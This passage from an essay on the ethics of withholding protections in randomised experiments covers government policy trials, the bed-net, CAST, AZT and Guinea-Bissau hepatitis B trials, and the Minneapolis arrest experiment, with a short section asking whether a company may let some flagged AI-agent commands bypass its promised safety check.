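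The disagreement is largely about how much the woman's consent can justify. MacKay (2018), in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*, cites research that found clinical trial participants often misunderstood what research is and judged poorly whether joining was good for them. This evidence supports London's floor for people who are ill and looking for help. It counts for less with a healthy volunteer who knows exactly what she is taking on, and London's allowance for voluntary risk already covers her.

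### What a government owes, and a shortage of places

The public policy scholar Douglas MacKay wanted a principle for government experiments. The philosopher Rebecca Kukla had already argued that researchers, simply as human beings, must not give participants less than justice entitles them to. MacKay doubts that this requires researchers to provide a service participants could not have obtained anyway, because withholding it takes nothing from them and a personal duty to supply it would be extremely demanding. But governments do have such duties, because they owe their residents things like security, schooling and health care.

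MacKay thinks that for each such duty a government must adopt the most effective policy that respects people's rights and that it could keep up if it raised and spent money justly. He calls this the best proven, morally and practically attainable and sustainable policy. His principle of policy equipoise permits an experiment only if, for every arm, experts either have no settled view on whether it is worse than that policy or know that it is better. Each arm is therefore compared with what the government owes, which may be more than it has been providing.

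MacKay tests the principle on Homebase, a New York City programme that helps households at risk of homelessness with problems such as rent arrears and with legal referrals. Between June and September 2010, the city randomly assigned 208 applicants to receive the help and 207 to go without it. Critics objected that the programme already worked. The city wanted to find out whether Homebase reduced shelter use and saved enough on shelters to pay for itself. MacKay notes that Homebase served about 5,500 households a year and turned away about 1,500 for lack of money, and that the trial did not increase the number turned away.

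Scarcity is a good reason for a lottery, which treats applicants equally and lets the city test whether the help works without reducing the number of places. But this argument justifies the treatment of applicants as a group better than the treatment of the people in the trial. In an ordinary year the city refused about one applicant in five, whereas people who entered the trial had an even chance of refusal. Applicants could not get the help without joining while the trial was enrolling, so participants' agreement is weak evidence that they accepted those odds.

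MacKay adds that the shortage may itself be unjust. If New York ought to have paid for everyone, it wronged every household it refused, and a lottery only gave households an equal chance of being wronged. He concludes that if Homebase was the best attainable policy, the trial wronged the people who went without it. The trial would also have had little value, because the city already knew enough to extend the programme to every eligible household. The trial did not break his rule if experts could reasonably doubt that Homebase was better than nothing, or if the city could not justly have afforded it for everyone.

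MacKay leaves the matter open, but the evidence he cites leaves plenty of room for doubt. Shelter use had risen more slowly in six districts with the Homebase programme than in six similar ones without it, but the city had not chosen the districts at random. More than 90% of the households that Homebase served between 2004 and 2009 stayed out of shelters for a year. MacKay counts this in the programme's favour, but it is weak evidence unless we know how many would have stayed out anyway. An operator who counts blocked commands has the same difficulty. The strongest defence of the trial is that nobody knew how much the programme achieved, and the shortage of places is a supporting reason.

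MacKay's original principle was strict, but he allowed exceptions where a government was already failing to provide what it owed. An experiment could then include an arm worse than the best attainable policy if the science required it and nobody did worse than under the existing policy. Residents also had to be unlikely to get the best attainable policy soon, and likely to get the tested policy if it worked. He thought participants were still wronged in these cases, but that the value of the research outweighed the wrong.

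MacKay later relaxed the principle itself. *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* (MacKay 2020) treats equipoise as one sufficient reason for assigning people at random, but no longer a necessary one. The assignment must still be consistent with the government's duties to participants and everyone else. A city may therefore test a generous scheme that it could never afford to give everyone, since the control group still gets what the city owes it.

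MacKay also thinks that governments may have a duty to experiment. Housing authorities in Seattle and the surrounding county randomly chose which families with rent vouchers would get help finding homes in neighbourhoods where poor children have better prospects. Of the families who got help, 54% moved to such a neighbourhood, compared with 14% of the others. Without the comparison, the authorities could not have known that the barriers to moving were so easy to lower.

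### Bed nets at different prices

Economists who run field trials in poor countries have argued about the same rule. In 2007, Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas tested how the price of an insecticide-treated bed net affects whether pregnant women in Kenya get one and use it. Such nets prevent malaria, so withholding them looks hard to defend. They randomly assigned 16 clinics to offer nets at one of four prices, from free to a tenth of the full cost. Another four clinics served as controls and had no access to the cheap nets. Free nets led to the highest uptake and use, and the finding helped persuade the Kenyan government to make nets free for pregnant women.

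Stephen Ziliak and Edward Teather-Posadas have criticised development economists for routinely breaching clinical equipoise in trials like this one. Picchio, in *What Role Should Equipoise Play in Experimental Development Economics?*, thinks the two critics apply the wrong rule. Economists have no patients, and they could not plausibly claim not to know whether a bed net or a gift of money helps people. They are usually asking something else, such as whether deworming tablets raise school attendance or which price gets the most nets into use.

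Picchio defends the Kenyan trial with policy equipoise. Before the trial, the economist Jeffrey Sachs and the World Health Organization favoured free nets, while William Easterly and a large health charity favoured a small price, on the theory that people use what they have paid for. 3ie's *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments* explains that such a dispute is thought to make a lottery fair because, if informed people disagree about the best policy, no participant can be said in advance to be worse off. This argument suits the clinics that sold nets at different prices better than the four control clinics, because on Picchio's own account neither camp was recommending that women go without a subsidy. For the control clinics the researchers needed another justification, such as a lack of nets or money to supply everybody.

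Picchio also insists that a trial must be able to change the minds of experts who disagree, but not all economists accept that trials can. Angus Deaton has argued that a trial which shows an effect without explaining it gives policymakers little basis for predicting what would happen elsewhere. Picchio therefore wants researchers to build on economic theory and earlier findings. Estimates of the cost of one such trial start at about $500,000, and a trial that persuades nobody uses up money that could have bought nets.

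He does not apply policy equipoise to every private experiment. He argues that a government's special obligations come from its power to coerce, and that public funding alone does not give researchers the same obligations. Officials who help with a private trial keep their own duties, as the Kenyan health ministry's staff did. Picchio leaves open what charities and companies owe the people they experiment on.

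### An operator who has made a promise

It is unsettled whether the rule binds a company that runs a safeguard on an AI agent. Suppose the company has told its users that it checks every command, and now wants to let a random share of flagged actions run. Paul Miller and Weijer's condition on a doctor's judgment would not bind the company, since it has no patients. Their appeal to trust comes closer to applying. A user who has stopped reading the commands because the company said it checks them depends on the company somewhat as a patient depends on a doctor.

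Under Miller and Brody's view, the company could run the experiment if it asked a question worth answering, designed the test well, kept the possible losses small and got valid consent, though people dispute whether accepting an app's terms counts as consent. The view is harder to apply to the colleague whose job the agent deletes by mistake. He bears the loss without having been asked while the company gains the knowledge, which is close to what most people mean by exploitation.

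Under London's account, the company would have to sort flagged actions by what someone could lose. Losing an afternoon or a draft affects personal interests, and the company could ask users to accept that risk. Deleting a clinic's patient records could threaten someone's health, so the company would have to keep the check on unless a reasonable minority of experts thought the action should run. Experts might think that about a job with a similar name, but are unlikely to think it about two thousand pods. Even for small losses, the company could not let actions run if a sandbox test would answer the same question.

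MacKay limits his principle to governments, but his argument also fits promises, because it depends on someone owing people a particular level of protection, and a promise can create that obligation as well as justice can. The baseline would then be the protection the company promised, so the company could not excuse a holdout by pointing out that rival products have no check. Scarcity would rarely excuse it either. New York could not pay for every household, but an automatic check can usually run on one more command at almost no cost. A lottery would be easier to defend for human review, if the company had too few reviewers to examine every flagged action and had never promised that they would.

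## How sure must people be that a protection works before withholding it is wrong?

Under clinical equipoise, a trial becomes wrong once no reasonable expert would still recommend going without the treatment. This standard depends heavily on experts having good reasons for their confidence, and doctors have sometimes been confident about a treatment that was killing their patients.

### Heart drugs that raised the death rate

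In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. They widely prescribed several drugs that suppressed the extra beats, assuming this would prevent deaths, but nobody had run a trial large enough to check.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute compared drugs that suppress extra heartbeats with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987. Some cardiologists objected to giving anyone a placebo. If anything, the design favoured the drugs, because it compared only patients for whom they seemed to be working. Each patient first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine until the doctors found one that cut the extra beats by at least 80%. The trial then randomly assigned patients to stay on that drug or switch to a placebo. The investigators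 worried so little about harm that they first planned a statistical test that could detect only a benefit.

In April 1989, the data monitoring committee recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. Echt and colleagues published the full figures in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The team went on testing moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not.

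The journalist Thomas Moore later estimated that drugs of this kind had killed about 50,000 Americans. His figure is very rough because it applies the death rate in CAST to many patients unlike those in the trial. But even a tenth of it would be more than a hundred times the trial's 37 extra deaths.

The cardiologists had good evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats and almost none that suppressing them saved lives.

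### How often the newer treatment wins

CAST was a single trial and may not be typical. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, a 2012 Cochrane review by Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues, pooled 743 publicly funded trials with almost 300,000 patients to find out how often researchers guess right about the treatments they test. The new treatments did better slightly more than half the time, but rarely by much, and on average they lowered the risk of death by about 5%. In the same group's earlier analysis of 624 American cancer trials, 30% had a statistically significant result, and four in five of those favoured the new treatment.

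The review's trials compared new treatments with established ones, so whenever the new treatment lost, the established one had held up. The trials are also a selected group, because researchers seldom run a trial when the answer looks obvious. For both reasons, the review doesn't show that a trusted protection has about an even chance of being useless. Djulbegovic regards the nearly even split as a sign that the system is fair to patients. If researchers could predict the winners, the results would be lopsided, and half of the patients would be getting a treatment that somebody could have known was worse.

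*A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) identified 363 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2001 and 2010 that tested practices doctors already followed. In 146 of them, or 40%, the practice was no better than what it had replaced, or worse. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. Wide use is therefore not proof that a practice works, and arrest for domestic assault is an example from policing. But researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, and surprising results are more likely to be published in a leading journal. The 40% therefore can't be applied to a protection that has already reduced the harm itself in randomised trials.

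### AZT in Africa and Asia

When later trials of zidovudine, also called AZT, began, doctors already had proof that the drug could protect babies from HIV. In 1994, Connor and colleagues reported a trial in the United States and France in which pregnant women with HIV took the drug for months and then received it by infusion during labour. Their babies took it for six weeks. About 8% of these babies caught HIV, compared with about 26% in the placebo group.

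Few women in poor countries could get this treatment. The drug alone cost about $800 for each mother and baby, many women first saw a midwife late in pregnancy, and most maternity wards could not give the infusion. Many mothers would also breastfeed, which can pass on the virus after birth. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in June 1994, experts recommended testing shorter and cheaper courses against a placebo.

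Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, physicians at the consumer group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1997. They counted 15 trials in developing countries in which some or all of the women received no drug against HIV, nine of them with American government money. They argued that, since the long course worked, researchers should instead test how far it could be shortened without losing the benefit, which they could do by giving every woman some AZT. A Harvard team in Thailand was already planning such a trial. Lurie and Wolfe also rejected the defence that the women would have got nothing anyway. They wrote that doctors in these countries did not doubt the drug, and that women went without it because their governments could not pay the price.

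Harold Varmus, who ran the US National Institutes of Health, and David Satcher, who ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), replied two weeks later. They said that health officials in the countries concerned had asked whether a course they could afford was better than no treatment, which was their current practice. They argued that comparing a short course with the long one might not answer this. If the short course did worse, nobody could tell whether it was still much better than nothing or hardly worth buying, because transmission rates differ from place to place. They also noted that AZT can cause anaemia, which was already common among pregnant women in these countries.

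Shaffer and colleagues gave 397 women in Bangkok either a placebo or AZT tablets from the 36th week of pregnancy until delivery. None of the women breastfed. HIV infected 18 babies in the AZT group (9.4%) and 37 in the placebo group (18.9%). When the investigators announced this in February 1998, sponsors stopped giving placebos in the other trials. One of these was in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, where mothers did breastfeed. Wiktor and colleagues found that about 16% of babies there had HIV at three months old if their mothers had taken the short course of AZT, compared with 25% if their mothers had taken a placebo.

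The Harvard team's trial, which Lallemant and colleagues reported in 2000, shows that both sides had a point. The team gave AZT to all 1,437 Thai women enrolled, for longer or shorter periods, so Lurie and Wolfe were right that researchers could run a trial without a placebo. At the first interim analysis, the team dropped the shortest course because it was clearly worse than the longest, with transmission of 10.5% against 4.1%. Varmus and Satcher had worried about this result. A health ministry that could afford only the shortest course would have learned that it was inferior, but not that it roughly halved the risk compared with a placebo, which the Bangkok trial could show because it had a placebo group. The ministry could have guessed the benefit from older records, but such records had badly misled the doctors in the Boston ECMO trial.

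The trial without a placebo also needed more than three times as many women and finished almost two years later. In Bangkok, the placebo group had 19 more infected babies than the AZT group. Whether the knowledge justified those additional infections depends largely on whether researchers who could have given the women the drug are excused because the women would not ordinarily have received it, and the results don't settle that.

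### The placebo rule in the Declaration of Helsinki

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, publishes the Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known code for research on people. The version in force during the dispute required that every patient in a trial, including those in the control arm, receive the best proven treatment. In 1999, drafters considered requiring only the best treatment the patient could otherwise have got, but the association did not adopt the change.

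Under the 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers must test a new intervention against the best proven one, with two exceptions. They may use a placebo, or nothing, when no proven intervention exists. They may also do so when they need such a comparison for compelling scientific reasons, but only if participants face no "additional risks of serious or irreversible harm" from not receiving the best proven intervention.

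CAST passes under the first exception, because no drug had been shown to prevent these deaths. The AZT trials would fail even if their scientific reasons were compelling, because HIV infection is irreversible. Under the second exception, the association measures added risk against the best proven intervention, wherever the participant lives, so researchers can't justify a placebo by pointing out that the local clinic doesn't offer that intervention.

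Many researchers find the Declaration of Helsinki's limits on placebos too strict. The US Food and Drug Administration stopped requiring foreign trials to follow the Declaration in 2008. In 2014, an expert panel convened by the WHO concluded that a vaccine trial could sometimes acceptably use a placebo even though an effective vaccine existed, for instance when a country needed to know how well the vaccine worked locally and no other trial design could show it. The panel set conditions on the size of the risk and the value of the answer.

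### The birth dose in Guinea-Bissau

In December 2025, the CDC agreed to fund a hepatitis B vaccine trial that tested all of these rules. The virus attacks the liver, and mothers can pass it to their babies at birth. According to Johns Hopkins University figures in Sowetan's *Guinea-Bissau stops vaccine study funded by Trump administration* (2026), a Reuters report, about 90% of babies exposed at birth or in their first year develop a chronic infection, and 15% to 25% of those die early of liver failure or cancer. The WHO recommends a dose of vaccine within 24 hours of birth, but Guinea-Bissau, a very poor country in West Africa, gives the first dose at six weeks.

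The trial was organised by the Bandim Health Project, a research station that the University of Southern Denmark runs in the capital, Bissau. Its leading scientists, Peter Aaby and Christine Stabell Benn, study what they call the non-specific effects of vaccines, meaning health effects other than protection against the target disease. They believe that some vaccines reduce deaths from unrelated infections and that others may increase them. The CDC offered $1.6 million for the trial. Semafor's *US plans to fund controversial hepatitis B vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau* reports that the news came days after a panel of American vaccine advisers voted to end the universal birth dose in the United States. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long been sceptical of vaccines.

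Bandim Health Project's *The broader health effects of Hepatitis B vaccination at birth* (2026), the original protocol, sets a target of at least 14,500 newborns and a maximum of 25,000, though news reports usually give the size of the trial as 14,000. Enrolment would stop early if the government introduced the birth dose. Each mother who consented would draw a sealed envelope. Half of the babies would get the hepatitis B vaccine with the usual newborn vaccines against tuberculosis and polio, and the other half would get only the usual ones. All would be due the ordinary doses at 6, 10 and 14 weeks. There would be no placebo. The researchers would vaccinate and exclude the baby of any mother known to carry the virus, but they would not test mothers for it. The main outcome was death or a hospital admission for infection in the first six weeks. The researchers would also look for eczema by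 the age of two and test the mental development of 500 children at five.

The researchers accepted that the birth dose prevents hepatitis B, citing a Cochrane review that found a 72% reduction in transmission from mother to child. They claimed equipoise about the vaccine's overall effect on health, since nobody had tested that effect in a randomised trial.

The researchers expected 4% of unvaccinated babies to die or go to hospital with an infection within six weeks, and they made the trial large enough to detect a 25% rise. Among 7,250 vaccinated babies, that rise would mean about 72 extra cases, including about 25 deaths if deaths rose in proportion. The vaccine's known benefit is roughly the same size. The WHO estimates that about 2% of children under five in Guinea-Bissau had hepatitis B in 2020, when the first dose already came at six weeks. If all of these children had caught it from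 their mothers, a 72% reduction would spare about 105 of the 7,250 babies and prevent 16 to 26 early deaths from liver disease.

The question was reasonable, because a harm of that size could cancel much or all of the benefit. But an expert would have to think such a harm more likely than not for the two options to look equal. Liver disease kills adults, so an infant's death may lose about three times as many years of life. Counting years instead of deaths lowers the required probability to between a fifth and a third, but the evidence fell far short of supporting even that. For deaths, the researchers relied mainly on two observational studies from West Africa of doses given later in infancy, and children who are vaccinated on time differ from others in many ways. The researchers' own planning figure for infection among one-year-olds was 13%, which would make the known benefit about six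 times larger and the case for equipoise even weaker.

Aaby and Benn's record did not help them persuade other experts. *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, reports that Danish colleagues have repeatedly accused them of playing down results that don't fit their theory. The researchers also argued for equipoise in their statement on the Bandim Health Project's website. Some critics said that the trial deprived children of a vital vaccine and others that it exposed them to a dangerous one. The researchers reasoned that both could not be right, and that the clash revealed a gap in the evidence. But opposite complaints in public debate don't meet Freedman's test, which requires a dispute among experts who have evidence for their views. If such complaints were enough, the profession would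 be in equipoise about every vaccine that has vocal opponents.

The trial's planned safeguards would also have missed the main risk. The data monitoring committee would meet when half of the babies had been enrolled and again at three-quarters, but babies with chronic hepatitis B usually seem healthy for years. The researchers planned to test only about 250 children for the virus, at age one. If 2% had it, that would be about five children, too few to compare the two groups.

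**From suspension to cancellation.** In January 2026, the government suspended the trial and called for a review. Health Policy Watch reported that the health minister, Quinhin Nantote, first told a briefing that the national ethics committee had not met about the trial, and later said the committee lacked the technical resources to approve it. The protocol lists an approval dated 5 November 2025, a few weeks before the military coup that brought Nantote to office. CIDRAP's *Danish university places hold on controversial hepatitis B vaccine study in Guinea-Bissau* reports that Ole Skøtt, then the university's dean of health sciences, said there might be conflicts of interest behind the local approval and that he had asked a WHO ethics committee to look at the protocol.

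WHO's *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau* (13 February 2026) called withholding the vaccine unethical. WHO saw no credible sign of danger from the vaccine that would justify the risk to the babies. It also thought the results would be biased because families would know who had been vaccinated, and it criticised the researchers for not at least screening mothers and vaccinating exposed babies. Within days, Guinea-Bissau's foreign minister, João Bernardo Vieira, said of the trial, "It's not going to happen, period."

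The researchers then revised the design to add a placebo and test every mother for hepatitis B and HIV, according to Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026), dated 4 August. UA.News' *Danish university approves hepatitis B study in Guinea-Bissau*, which summarises a report in the *Guardian*, says that babies of infected mothers would get the vaccine and stay out of the trial, so only babies whose mothers had tested negative would be randomly assigned. The Guinean ethics committee approved this version on 14 July, according to the protocol, and the Danish university's research ethics committee gave a favourable opinion on 30 September. Four members of the Danish committee resigned over ethical objections. One of them, Stig Børresen Hansen, who had been one of the committee's two reviewers of the study, said that the researchers were entering children in a lottery to test a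 hypothesis, and that the losers might face a risk of infection.

On 7 October, the new dean, Jakob Grauslund, approved the revised study. He told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the study could not begin without final authorisation from the government (*Hepatitis B vaccine study condemned as unethical wins approval from Danish university*). Nantote said he was outraged to learn from the media that the study might go ahead, and that the suspension still stood. In mid-October, police raided the research station and seized batches of vaccine. By 22 October, the lead investigator, Frederik Schaltz-Buchholzer, had said that the trial would not take place, according to EconoTimes' *Researcher Says Guinea-Bissau Newborn Hepatitis B Trial Will Not Proceed* (2026).

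International news organisations reported the cancellation on 5 November. Al Jazeera cited a researcher who said the trial had failed to get government approval, and noted that officials had not commented. Head Topics' *Guinea-Bissau Cancels US-Funded Hepatitis B Vaccine Trial Over Ethics* reports that, according to Grauslund, the researchers had not enrolled or vaccinated any babies.

### Was anything withheld?

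The researchers' main defence, set out in Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026), is that no child in the trial would get fewer vaccines than under national policy, and half would get one more. The government did not plan to introduce the birth dose until 2028.

The estimates above show what this argument gets right. If 14,500 babies are born and nobody runs the trial, about 290 become infected at the WHO's 2% rate. If the researchers vaccinate half of them at birth, about 185 do, and if they vaccinate all of them, about 80 do. The trial therefore prevents about 105 infections compared with no trial, but allows about 105 that the researchers could have prevented by vaccinating everyone they enrol. The true differences would be smaller, because some children catch the virus at home and the researchers would have given some doses several days after birth, when the vaccine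 works less well. The researchers and the WHO could agree on all of these figures, but they disagree about which comparison decides whether the researchers have wronged the babies in the control arm.

Having no trial is a reasonable baseline for a person who can't change what happens without one. If Guinea-Bissau had no birth dose because no vaccine was available, a lottery for 7,250 doses would be as fair as the lottery for places in New York's Homebase programme. But the researchers were going to be in the maternity ward seven days a week, with staff, consent forms and a supply of the vaccine, which costs less than a dollar a dose. If a mother drew an envelope that assigned her baby no birth dose, the obstacle would have been the design of the study. The WHO's objection that researchers must not exploit scarcity is strong because the country's shortage explained why babies elsewhere went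 without the vaccine, but didn't justify withholding it from babies in the trial.

The researchers compared their situation with the HIV debate of the 1990s, but the cases differ. The long AZT course cost about $800 and required care that most clinics could not give. Giving it to every woman would also have left health ministries without a direct answer about the unproven short course. In Guinea-Bissau, the proven intervention was cheap and practical, and the government had decided in 2024 to adopt it. Under MacKay's principle, that decision is evidence about what the government owed its newborns, since it had already chosen the better policy and only had to carry it out. The researchers could argue that the government does not owe newborns the vaccine in 2026 if it really cannot deliver it before 2028, but that would not show that researchers who can deliver it may withhold it.

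The best argument for the trial is that stopping it helps nobody. If it had begun in early 2026, several thousand babies who went without a birth dose would have had one by the end of the year. It seems odd to condemn a study for leaving half of its participants as they were while nobody blames the donors who did nothing for any of them. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer has used this argument to defend some research in poor countries.

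The argument has two weaknesses. First, people who take on a relationship with someone often acquire duties that strangers lack. A driver who stops at an accident and bandages one of two victims may do more good than a passer-by who never stops, but if he has a second bandage in his hand, he still needs a reason for not using it. The researchers had a reason, the knowledge they hoped to gain, so the argument returns to whether the doubt was serious enough. Second, the baseline was not fixed. Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026), a BBC report, quotes the WHO's representative in the country, Walter Kazadi Mulombo, as saying that officials are considering introducing the birth dose in the first quarter of 2027. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused this. But anyone who defends a control arm by predicting what people would otherwise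 get has to allow for that changing, particularly when critics are working to change it.

The revised protocol is much easier to defend. Testing the mothers would have prevented most of the expected infections in the control arm and protected exposed babies who otherwise had no protection at birth. The researchers had originally resisted screening partly because infected mothers had no guaranteed access to treatment, a real difficulty but a poor reason to leave their babies unvaccinated. Most European countries also give the birth dose only to babies of infected mothers, so a reasonable minority of experts recommends what the new control arm would have received. But they recommend it for European households, and in Guinea-Bissau, where nearly a fifth of people carry the virus, a baby can catch it from a relative before the first dose at six weeks. On a literal reading of the Declaration of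 Helsinki, even this small risk of an irreversible infection rules out the placebo, although London's version of equipoise might permit it.

Researchers could also have learned from real scarcity without creating any. In the 1980s, The Gambia could not introduce hepatitis B vaccination everywhere at once, so researchers had vaccination teams adopt it one after another in random order over about four years, and compared children born before and after each team began. Guinea-Bissau could introduce its birth dose the same way if it also has to proceed in stages. The comparison would be less precise than one between individual babies, and harder to run in Bissau, where one hospital has about 8,000 of the roughly 10,000 births a year at the planned trial sites. But no health worker would have to withhold a vaccine they had on hand from a newborn.

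## What happened when police left arrest to chance?

No police force has enough officers to protect everybody at once, and until the 1970s hardly anybody had measured what usual police methods prevented. In 1972 and 1973, the police department in Kansas City, Missouri, tested routine patrol, in which officers drive around an area between calls to be seen. In some parts of the city, officers stopped patrolling and came only when called. In others, they patrolled as usual, or the department sent extra officers to patrol more (Garner and Visher 1988). The level of patrol made no difference to crime, residents' attitudes or their satisfaction with the police.

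The police chief, Clarence Kelley, had to stop and restart the experiment after he realised that his officers were not following the design. Other researchers called it too weak a test of whether patrol deters crime, so it is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. It was fairly easy to defend ethically, because officers still answered calls and nobody could point to a resident whom a passing car would have saved. An experiment on assaults at home is harder to defend, because the officer is standing in front of the person who needs protection and has to decide whether to arrest the attacker.

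### A pad of coloured forms

American police in the 1970s seldom arrested a man for a minor assault on his wife or girlfriend. Records from several departments showed arrests in 5% or 6% of domestic disturbances, although observers who rode with police in three big cities in 1966 saw arrests in 17% of violent misdemeanours (less serious crimes). Many officers thought the courts would do nothing and the couple's problems had no solution. Psychologists wanted the police to mediate, and women's groups wanted them to treat the violence as a crime. In 85% of a sample of spouse killings from the 1970s, police had intervened at least once in the previous two years. But nobody could tell from those records whether more arrests would have saved any victims.

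The criminologist Lawrence Sherman and the sociologist Richard Berk worked with the Minneapolis police to compare the three approaches for the Police Foundation, a research organisation in Washington. Sherman and Berk (1984) explain in *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* that an officer could include a case in the experiment if the suspect and victim were both present and there was probable cause to believe that the suspect had, in the past four hours, assaulted a spouse or someone they lived with. Cases of severe or life-threatening injury were ineligible. The police chief, Anthony Bouza, signed an order that also excluded any case in which the suspect attacked the officers, the victim persistently demanded an arrest, or both people had injuries. In all the remaining cases, state law allowed but did not require the police to arrest the suspect.

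Each officer carried a pad of report forms in three colours, which the researchers had put in random order. The colour of the top form determined whether the officer was to arrest the suspect, send him away for eight hours, or give advice, which could include mediation. Staff then tried to interview the victim in person and to phone her every two weeks for 24 weeks, and they searched police records for new violence by the same man. The officers entered 314 cases into the experiment between March 1981 and August 1982.

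| Response on the form | Cases | Officer followed the form | New violence within six months, police records | New violence within six months, victims' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 92 | 99% | 10% | 19% |
| Advice | 108 | 78% | 19% | 37% |
| Send away | 114 | 73% | 24% | 33% |

The percentages for new violence are estimates from a statistical model. Arrest did best on both measures, but in the police records it was reliably better only than sending the suspect away, and in the interviews only than advice. The legal scholar Richard Lempert (1989), in *Humility Is a Virtue*, suspected that the sample was too small to show that arrest beat both. He added that the results could also look this way if arrest had taught women not to call the police again. Sherman and Cohn, in *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy*, thought this unlikely, because someone other than the victim had made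 55% of the original calls, and victims were equally willing to give interviews whatever the police had done.

### Which cases reached the pad

Officers did not follow the form in 56 of the 314 cases. In 45 of these they arrested a man they should have advised or sent away, often, it seems, because he would not cooperate. Arrest was the officers' last resort, so the most difficult men tended to end up in custody whatever treatment the form assigned. Comparing the arrested men with the others would therefore make arrest look worse than it was. When researchers later accounted for these departures in their model, the estimated benefit of arrest became much larger.

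More seriously, officers could see the colour of the next form before deciding whether a case qualified. An officer who thought a suspect deserved a break could have left him out when the top form assigned arrest. Staff checked that forms came back in order. This would have exposed an officer who skipped a form to reach a different colour, but not one who never reported the case. Observers were supposed to ride along, but eligible cases were so rare that they waited weeks to see one. They also tried following the police radio in their own car, without success. Three officers supplied almost 28% of the cases, and most of the others handed in one or two.

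If officers did leave cases out in this way, they probably kept the worse men for arrest and made its benefit look too small. But that is a guess about their motives. Officers could also have left out hardened offenders because they thought arresting them was pointless, which would make the benefit look too large.

The follow-up was also incomplete. Staff obtained a first interview with 62% of the victims, and only 49% completed all 12 follow-ups. The new violence that victims reported included threats and damage to property. Ann Witte and her colleagues reanalysed the interviews and found that most of the benefit of arrest had disappeared within six months, although it lasted longer in Berk and Sherman's analysis of police records. Men arrested in Minneapolis also usually spent a night in jail, unlike those in many other cities, and a judge formally punished only three of the 136.

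Sherman and Berk concluded that police should probably arrest in most minor cases. They also warned that legislatures should not yet require arrest, because the sample was too small to rule out that "for some kinds of people, arrest may only make matters worse".

### One result in three hundred newspapers

Police departments acted on the recommendation faster than on the warning. Sherman and Cohn telephoned the departments of cities with more than 100,000 people in 1984, 1985 and 1986. Among the 117 cities with data for all three years, the share that preferred arrest for minor domestic assaults rose from 10% to 30% to 43%. By 1986, 84 of them had heard of the experiment, and 45% of those said it had influenced their policy. Other influences also favored arrest, including a federal task force and a well-known television film about a battered wife. In 1985 a jury awarded $2.6 million against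 the police of Torrington, Connecticut, who had stood by while a man kicked his wounded wife in the head, and the award frightened other departments. By 1991 about 15 states had made arrest mandatory.

Sherman had worked hard for the attention. He gave the preliminary results to the *New York Times* in April 1983. A year later he released the final results on the Sunday of a holiday weekend, when there would be less competing news, and more than 300 newspapers carried them. He had also persuaded a local television station to film the experiment, partly so that national news programmes would have footage.

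Lempert had first objected in 1984, when he was editing the *Law & Society Review*, to publicizing the study through a mass media campaign, because researchers can't control which cautions get reported and politicians may feel forced to act. He had no complaint about publishing the study in a scholarly journal, and only mild doubts about sending summaries to police chiefs. He was particularly troubled that Sherman had released preliminary findings a year early to keep his promise to the television station.

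Lempert's main point was that the effect of an arrest policy may depend on a city's unemployment, its jails and how its police behave. By contrast, he thought a drug that works in one group of people will usually work in another, and that biologists often know when to expect an exception. He would have accepted a single study if it had covered ten cities and given consistent results. He also listed harms that nobody in Minneapolis had measured, such as men losing their jobs after an arrest or becoming more violent because of it.

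Sherman and Cohn answered that medicine doesn't wait for replication either. American regulators licensed the hepatitis B vaccine after one trial in 1,083 volunteers. They added that a policy is easier to reverse than a dam. They also argued that delay harms people. A journal took almost a year to publish a trial showing that many women with early breast cancer did not need to lose the whole breast, and surgeons operated on more than 100,000 breast cancer patients in that year.

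Lempert called this the strongest part of their case, because doing nothing is also a treatment, and women were suffering violence under it every day. He said that if he were a police chief with a policy against arrest, he would change it because of the Minneapolis experiment, but he would not require arrest.

Sherman and Cohn were right that publicity helped produce better evidence. The number of departments in their panel willing to repeat the experiment rose from 12 to 26 in a year, and the National Institute of Justice, which had funded Minneapolis, eventually paid for six replications. But they were too hopeful about how easily policy changes. A department can quickly rewrite its orders, but a state law requiring arrest stays in force until the legislature repeals it, and it prevents researchers in that state from testing the alternative. Mandatory arrest laws spread before the replications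 produced results, and later findings did little to change them.

### Milwaukee, with sealed envelopes

The six cities were Atlanta, Charlotte, Colorado Springs, Milwaukee, Omaha and Dade County, which includes Miami. Several fixed the weakness of the coloured pads. In Charlotte, for example, officers first reported that a case qualified, and a computer then chose the response based on the second shown on the dispatch system's clock.

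*The Variable Effects of Arrest on Criminal Careers* (Sherman, Schmidt and colleagues, 1992) reports the results of Milwaukee's experiment, which ran from April 1987 to August 1988. A team of 35 officers decided whether each case was eligible, checked for outstanding warrants and then called the research office, where staff opened a sealed envelope to find the assigned response. There were three possible responses: an ordinary arrest, after which suspects spent about 11 hours or more in custody; a short arrest, with release after about three hours; or a warning that the police would arrest the suspect if they had to come back that evening. The officers departed from the assigned response in only 20 of the 1,200 cases (less than 2%), compared with 18% in Minneapolis.

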